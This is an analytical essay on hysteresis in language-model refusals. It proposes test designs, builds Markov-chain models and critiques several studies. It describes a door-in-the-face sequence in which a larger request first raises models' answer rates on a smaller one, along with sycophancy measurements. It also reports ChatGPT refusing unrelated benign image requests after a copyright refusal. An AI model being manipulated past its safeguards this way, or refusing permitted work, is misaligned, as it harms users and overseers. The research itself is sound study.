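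*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) illustrates this with simulated moods. Agents with a mood variable that carried over from turn to turn followed one path down and a different path back up. The area between the two paths was 4.4 with simple carry-over and 21.2 with strong momentum. Without the variable, the area was zero by construction.

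In a chat, the carried state is the conversation, including the model's own replies, so the same request can follow different text each time. A reasoning trace also carries state within a single reply. Some products may also keep state outside the visible text, for example in notes saved between chats or in a safety filter that tracks the session. A test of the model alone has to exclude these.

### A test for hysteresis

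A full test would use the same continuum of requests under five conditions:

1. **Ascending:** all the requests in one conversation, from benign to harmful, with the model's replies left in place.
2. **Descending:** the same requests in the opposite order.
3. **Shuffled:** the same requests in one conversation, in random order.
4. **Fresh:** each request alone in a new conversation.
5. **Swapped replies:** a conversation that stops just before a borderline request, run once with a refusal as the model's earlier reply and once with an answer. The user's messages stay the same.

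Suppose the model switches from answering to refusing at 0.62 as requests become more alarming, and from refusing to answering at 0.41 as they become milder. The gap is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21. Between those two points the model keeps doing what it was already doing, which is persistence. If the switches came at 0.41 going up and 0.62 coming down, the gap would be −0.21. That would be contrast, where a request looks worse after mild ones and acceptable after alarming ones.

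The fresh condition shows where the gap comes from. A fresh threshold of 0.62 would mean that earlier answers have no effect and earlier refusals cause the whole gap. The fresh condition also shows shifts that the gap doesn't measure. If the threshold is 0.3 in both directions but 0.5 in fresh conversations, there is no hysteresis, but being in an ongoing conversation has made the model more cautious.

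Each series should run to the end, because stopping at the first change of response would produce a small gap that looks like contrast, even in a model with no memory.

Hysteresis can also make a boundary look more gradual than it is. Suppose the probability of refusal follows a logistic curve with a slope of 20, which gives it a width of 0.22, and the threshold is 0.41 after a refusal and 0.62 after an answer. If a researcher pools equal numbers of requests from the two cases, the combined curve has a width of 0.35.

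### What else a conversation changes

Putting a series into one conversation can change the shape of the curve as well as its position. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings were close to a step, and even small wins often got nearly the highest rating. In two models they tested further, doubling the amount multiplied the rating by about 1.13 with separate prompts, by 1.3 to 1.5 when the model could see its earlier ratings, and by 1.8 to 2.0 when it rated all the amounts together.

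These were ratings of feelings, and a model may be more likely to spread numbers along a scale than to spread out its refusals. But refusal could show the same effect, and a conversation would then make a sharp boundary look graded. Individual runs with earlier ratings in context also varied widely, from nearly straight lines to near-steps, so a few conversations would not be enough to estimate a typical curve.

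Telling a model to ignore earlier turns does not reliably undo their effect. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with a simulated user who repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then told the model to disregard those claims. The study's "hysteresis gap" is the probability of that wrong answer after the reset minus its probability in a clean conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the gap was 0.26. Retractions, firmer instructions and requests to double-check restored normal behaviour in only two or three of 14 combinations of model and question set.

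Deleting the history worked in all 14, as it was almost certain to, because what remained was nearly a fresh prompt. Shnaidman's gap measures the effect a conversation leaves behind but doesn't compare an ascending series with a descending one, so a model with a large gap would not necessarily show hysteresis along a continuum.

### Persistence as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a simple way to describe persistence, with the chance of each outcome depending only on the previous one. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.9 after a refusal and 0.2 after an answer, so it answers with probability 0.8 after an answer. The trace is the chance of repeating a refusal plus the chance of repeating an answer, here 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. If the previous outcome made no difference, the trace would be 1.

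Subtracting 1 from the trace gives 0.7, the factor by which the memory shrinks each turn:

| Turns later | Chance of refusal if the model first refused | If it first answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| 2 | 83% | 34% | 49 points |
| 3 | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17 points |
| 10 | 68% | 65% | 3 points |

Both columns approach 67%, the model's long-run refusal rate.

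The trace depends on the requests as well as the model. If a model had a slope of 20 and thresholds of 0.41 after a refusal and 0.62 after an answer, a run of requests at 0.515 would have a trace of 1.78. A run of plainly benign requests at 0.1 would have a trace of 1.00, because the model would answer them whatever came before.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated traces for refusal, sycophancy (going along with the user's view) and hallucination (giving a wrong answer). They ordered questions from existing test sets so that each resembled the one before, then gave runs of these questions to Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 conversations for each model and test set. They also ran two further analyses, one with the questions shuffled and one comparing replies to the same question after different earlier outcomes. The table gives the traces,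 with the last column calculated from the probabilities they report for Llama.

| Behaviour and test set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user unsure but right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user confident but wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
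| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Refusal is by far the most persistent behaviour in the first column. With a memory factor of 0.57, the effect of a refusal would fall below 1% of its original size after about nine turns.

### Persistence without memory

A run of similar requests produces a high trace even if the model remembers nothing. Imagine that a model refuses 90% of requests about weapons and 10% of requests about medicine, whatever came before, and that half the conversations concern each topic. A refusal then mostly signals that the topic is weapons, so the next request is probably about weapons too. The chance that a refusal follows a refusal is

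(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.82

The chance that an answer follows an answer is also 0.82, so the trace is 1.64, slightly higher than the real models' values. Shuffling the requests across topics lowers the trace to 1.

Simhi and colleagues attribute the drop after shuffling to the models' history mattering less when the topic keeps changing. That could be part of the reason, but a model without memory would show the same drop. Sending each question in a separate conversation, in the same order, would show how much of the 1.57 comes from the order of the questions. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) has the same confound. It describes refusals that recurred on certain topics in a single 86-turn conversation.

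Comparing replies to the same question removes most of the confound and most of the persistence. On SORRY-Bench, Llama was 17 percentage points more likely to refuse a question if it had refused the previous one. On Do-Not-Answer, it was 5 points more likely. By this measure, refusal is no more persistent than sycophancy. The earlier refusal may not have caused even these differences, because whatever led the model to refuse one question could also have led it to refuse the next.

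There is still some evidence that earlier conversation affects refusal. Simhi and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a question that appears in more than one conversation should almost always get the same reply if context doesn't matter. But Llama refused in some conversations and answered in others on 10% of the repeated questions from SORRY-Bench and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, rounding noise changed only 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts, though the number of repeats may not be comparable between the two studies.

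The conversations were also unusual in that each opened with an example of the assistant refusing, which probably made refusals more common throughout. The keyword list counted any reply containing "cannot" or "do not" as a refusal, so it may have included some ordinary advice on sensitive topics. Such errors would cluster by topic and raise the trace.

The paper's title refers to a "geometric trap". The average activations for refusing and for answering were 34 to 67 degrees apart, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for hallucinating and not hallucinating, and behaviours with larger angles had higher traces. But shuffling the questions barely changed the angles, though it lowered the traces for refusal nearly to 1. A large angle therefore shows that the model's activations clearly distinguish refusing from answering, but not that the model has trouble switching between them.

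### Swapping the model's own answer

The cleanest way to test whether a reply affects the next one is to change only that reply. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this for opinions in 22 open models, using 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Each conversation contained two questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, so the two versions differed by a single token, and measured the change in the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" for the second question.

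The inserted answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

The direction of the change varied much more. An earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for every pair in that small Qwen3 model, but for only 19% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. In 15 of the 19 chat models, fewer than half the pairs moved in the same direction as the first answer. This looks like contrast, but some of it may be consistency, since someone who says that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. A refusal study could avoid this ambiguity by pairing requests so that refusing one gives no logical reason to answer the other.

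Part of the mechanism resembles the refusal direction. Removing one direction shared across topics from a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. But later layers could respond to that direction in opposite ways. One version of Qwen3-4B moved towards its earlier answer in 12% of pairs when its system prompt described a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. If refusal works similarly, the same model could show persistence under one system prompt and contrast under another.

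### A refusal followed by a smaller request

People sometimes agree to a modest request more readily after turning down a large one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face effect. On a continuum of requests, the modest one is a single step below the refused one, and a contrast effect would make a model more likely to answer it after the refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested this on nine commercial models in August 2026.

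The main experiment used 60 requests for a mildly unfair opinion, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. The larger version of that request asked the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model received each smaller request ten times under four conditions. The table shows how often seven of the models answered the smaller requests.

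| Model | Asked alone | After answering a neutral question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 11% | 44% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7% | <1% | 16% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 5% | 14% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | <1% | <1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 59% | 41% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 12% | 33% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | <1% | <1% | 2% |

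(The column for unrelated requests comes from a separate run, in which the repeated conditions differed from these by about two points at most.)

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost equally often when the request came alone. Putting the larger request first raised Opus 5's answer rate by 36.5 points and lowered Gemini's by 23. Gemini also stopped answering after a harmless question about the same topic, which it had answered. Any earlier turn seems to make Gemini more cautious about these requests, so the drop isn't an earlier refusal carrying over. A researcher who compared only the first two conditions would miss this and conclude that Gemini's refusals persist.

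A rough measure of hysteresis is the difference between how often a model answers the smaller request after the larger version (a step down) and after the neutral question (a step up). All nine models answered more often after the larger version, by 1 to 55 points. This is contrast, although the effect was close to zero in models such as Gemini. The comparison is imperfect because the two opening requests differ in content as well as in how the models responded to them.

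The effect in Opus 5 is only partly a response to refusing, since the model fully refused the larger request just 57.5% of the time. It answered the smaller request in 42% of conversations after a full refusal, and in at least 97% after a partial or full answer to the larger one. This is the similar-requests confound again, since a model that will partly rank the agencies in one industry will probably name a single agency. Counting only conversations with a refusal reduces the estimated gain to 27–34 points, depending on the weighting.

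### Requests that the model refuses only sometimes

Earlier turns should matter most for requests near the threshold. To find such requests, the same study sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models, then retried each refused prompt four times unless it was clearly harmful. A prompt counted as movable for a model if the model refused it in some retries but not others. There were 399 movable combinations of prompt and model, and many involved benign requests that only look unsafe.

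The door-in-the-face effect disappeared on these prompts. No model answered significantly more often after the larger version, and Opus 5 answered 13 points less often, though that could be chance with only 30 prompts. Answering a harmless question first made little difference, but an unrelated refusal lowered the answer rate by 6 to 28 points in the five models with enough prompts to measure it, which looks more like persistence. The same model can show contrast on one kind of request and persistence on another. Each condition ran only once per prompt, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

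Selecting movable prompts can bias later comparisons. Models answered these prompts 42% of the time during screening but only 23% of the time when the study sent them alone again. Using the screening rate as the baseline would have shown a 19-point fall that had nothing to do with earlier turns. The study avoided this by taking new measurements for every condition.

Refusal depended far more on what a prompt asked for than on what came before it. The study rewrote 265 movable requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, to ask for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every attempt.

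Movable prompts would also suit the swapped-replies test, because the model produces both a refusal and an answer to the same request. Researchers could place each reply in the conversation history and compare how the model responds next, without writing artificial replies.

### Image refusals that spread through a chat

Earlier turns in a chat can lead ChatGPT to refuse unrelated image requests. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) tested this in ChatGPT's web interface on 14 November 2025. DeVilling opened 30 chats by uploading a watermarked photo of a room and asking ChatGPT to remove the text. After ChatGPT refused, and then refused to recreate the room, DeVilling asked in each chat for four unrelated images, including a kitchen and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten chats without the photo, it produced all 40 images. It wrote a Python function whenever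 asked in both groups, and starting a new chat restored image generation.

The four successes came in four different chats, and ChatGPT refused all seven of the image requests that followed them. It also refused 80 of the 83 image requests that followed a refused one. The trace within these 30 chats is therefore about 0.96, which suggests no persistence. Adding the ten control chats raises it to 1.77. The chats differed from their opening turns onward, and a Markov chain based only on the previous outcome can't describe that lasting difference.

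DeVilling offers two explanations. The service might mark the whole session after a copyright refusal, or the filter for image requests might read the earlier conversation and misjudge what follows. The results don't show which is correct. In either case, the cause may be outside the language model, as were the service-level blocks that affected Claude's results in *RefusalBench*.

The control chats had no photo and no earlier exchange, so we can't tell whether the refusal or the photo caused the effect. Uploading the same photo with a permitted request would separate the two explanations. The paper also reports that the effect didn't fade over about ten minutes, but that claim is shaky because the analysis sorts all 120 requests by time, although the paper notes that times weren't systematically recorded for the first 20 chats.

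### Path-dependence in training

Researchers also use "hysteresis" to describe training, where the model's weights carry the state forward. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting called β controls the trade-off between fitting those preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen trained copies of Mistral 7B by two routes that ended at the same β. One used 0.01 for 200 steps, and the other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200.

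On a few logic questions, the final models' average margin in favour of the correct answer was +0.29 after the direct route and −0.12 after the detour, over five runs of each. But the detour also involved twice as much training, which could explain the difference by itself. A third group trained at 0.01 for all 400 steps would show whether the path mattered.

None of Pollanen's tests measured refusal. Even if the order of training did affect where a model starts to refuse, the effect would be present in the first reply of every new chat. Two models trained in different orders would have different thresholds in fresh conversations, but the effect would not create a gap between ascending and descending series in either model.
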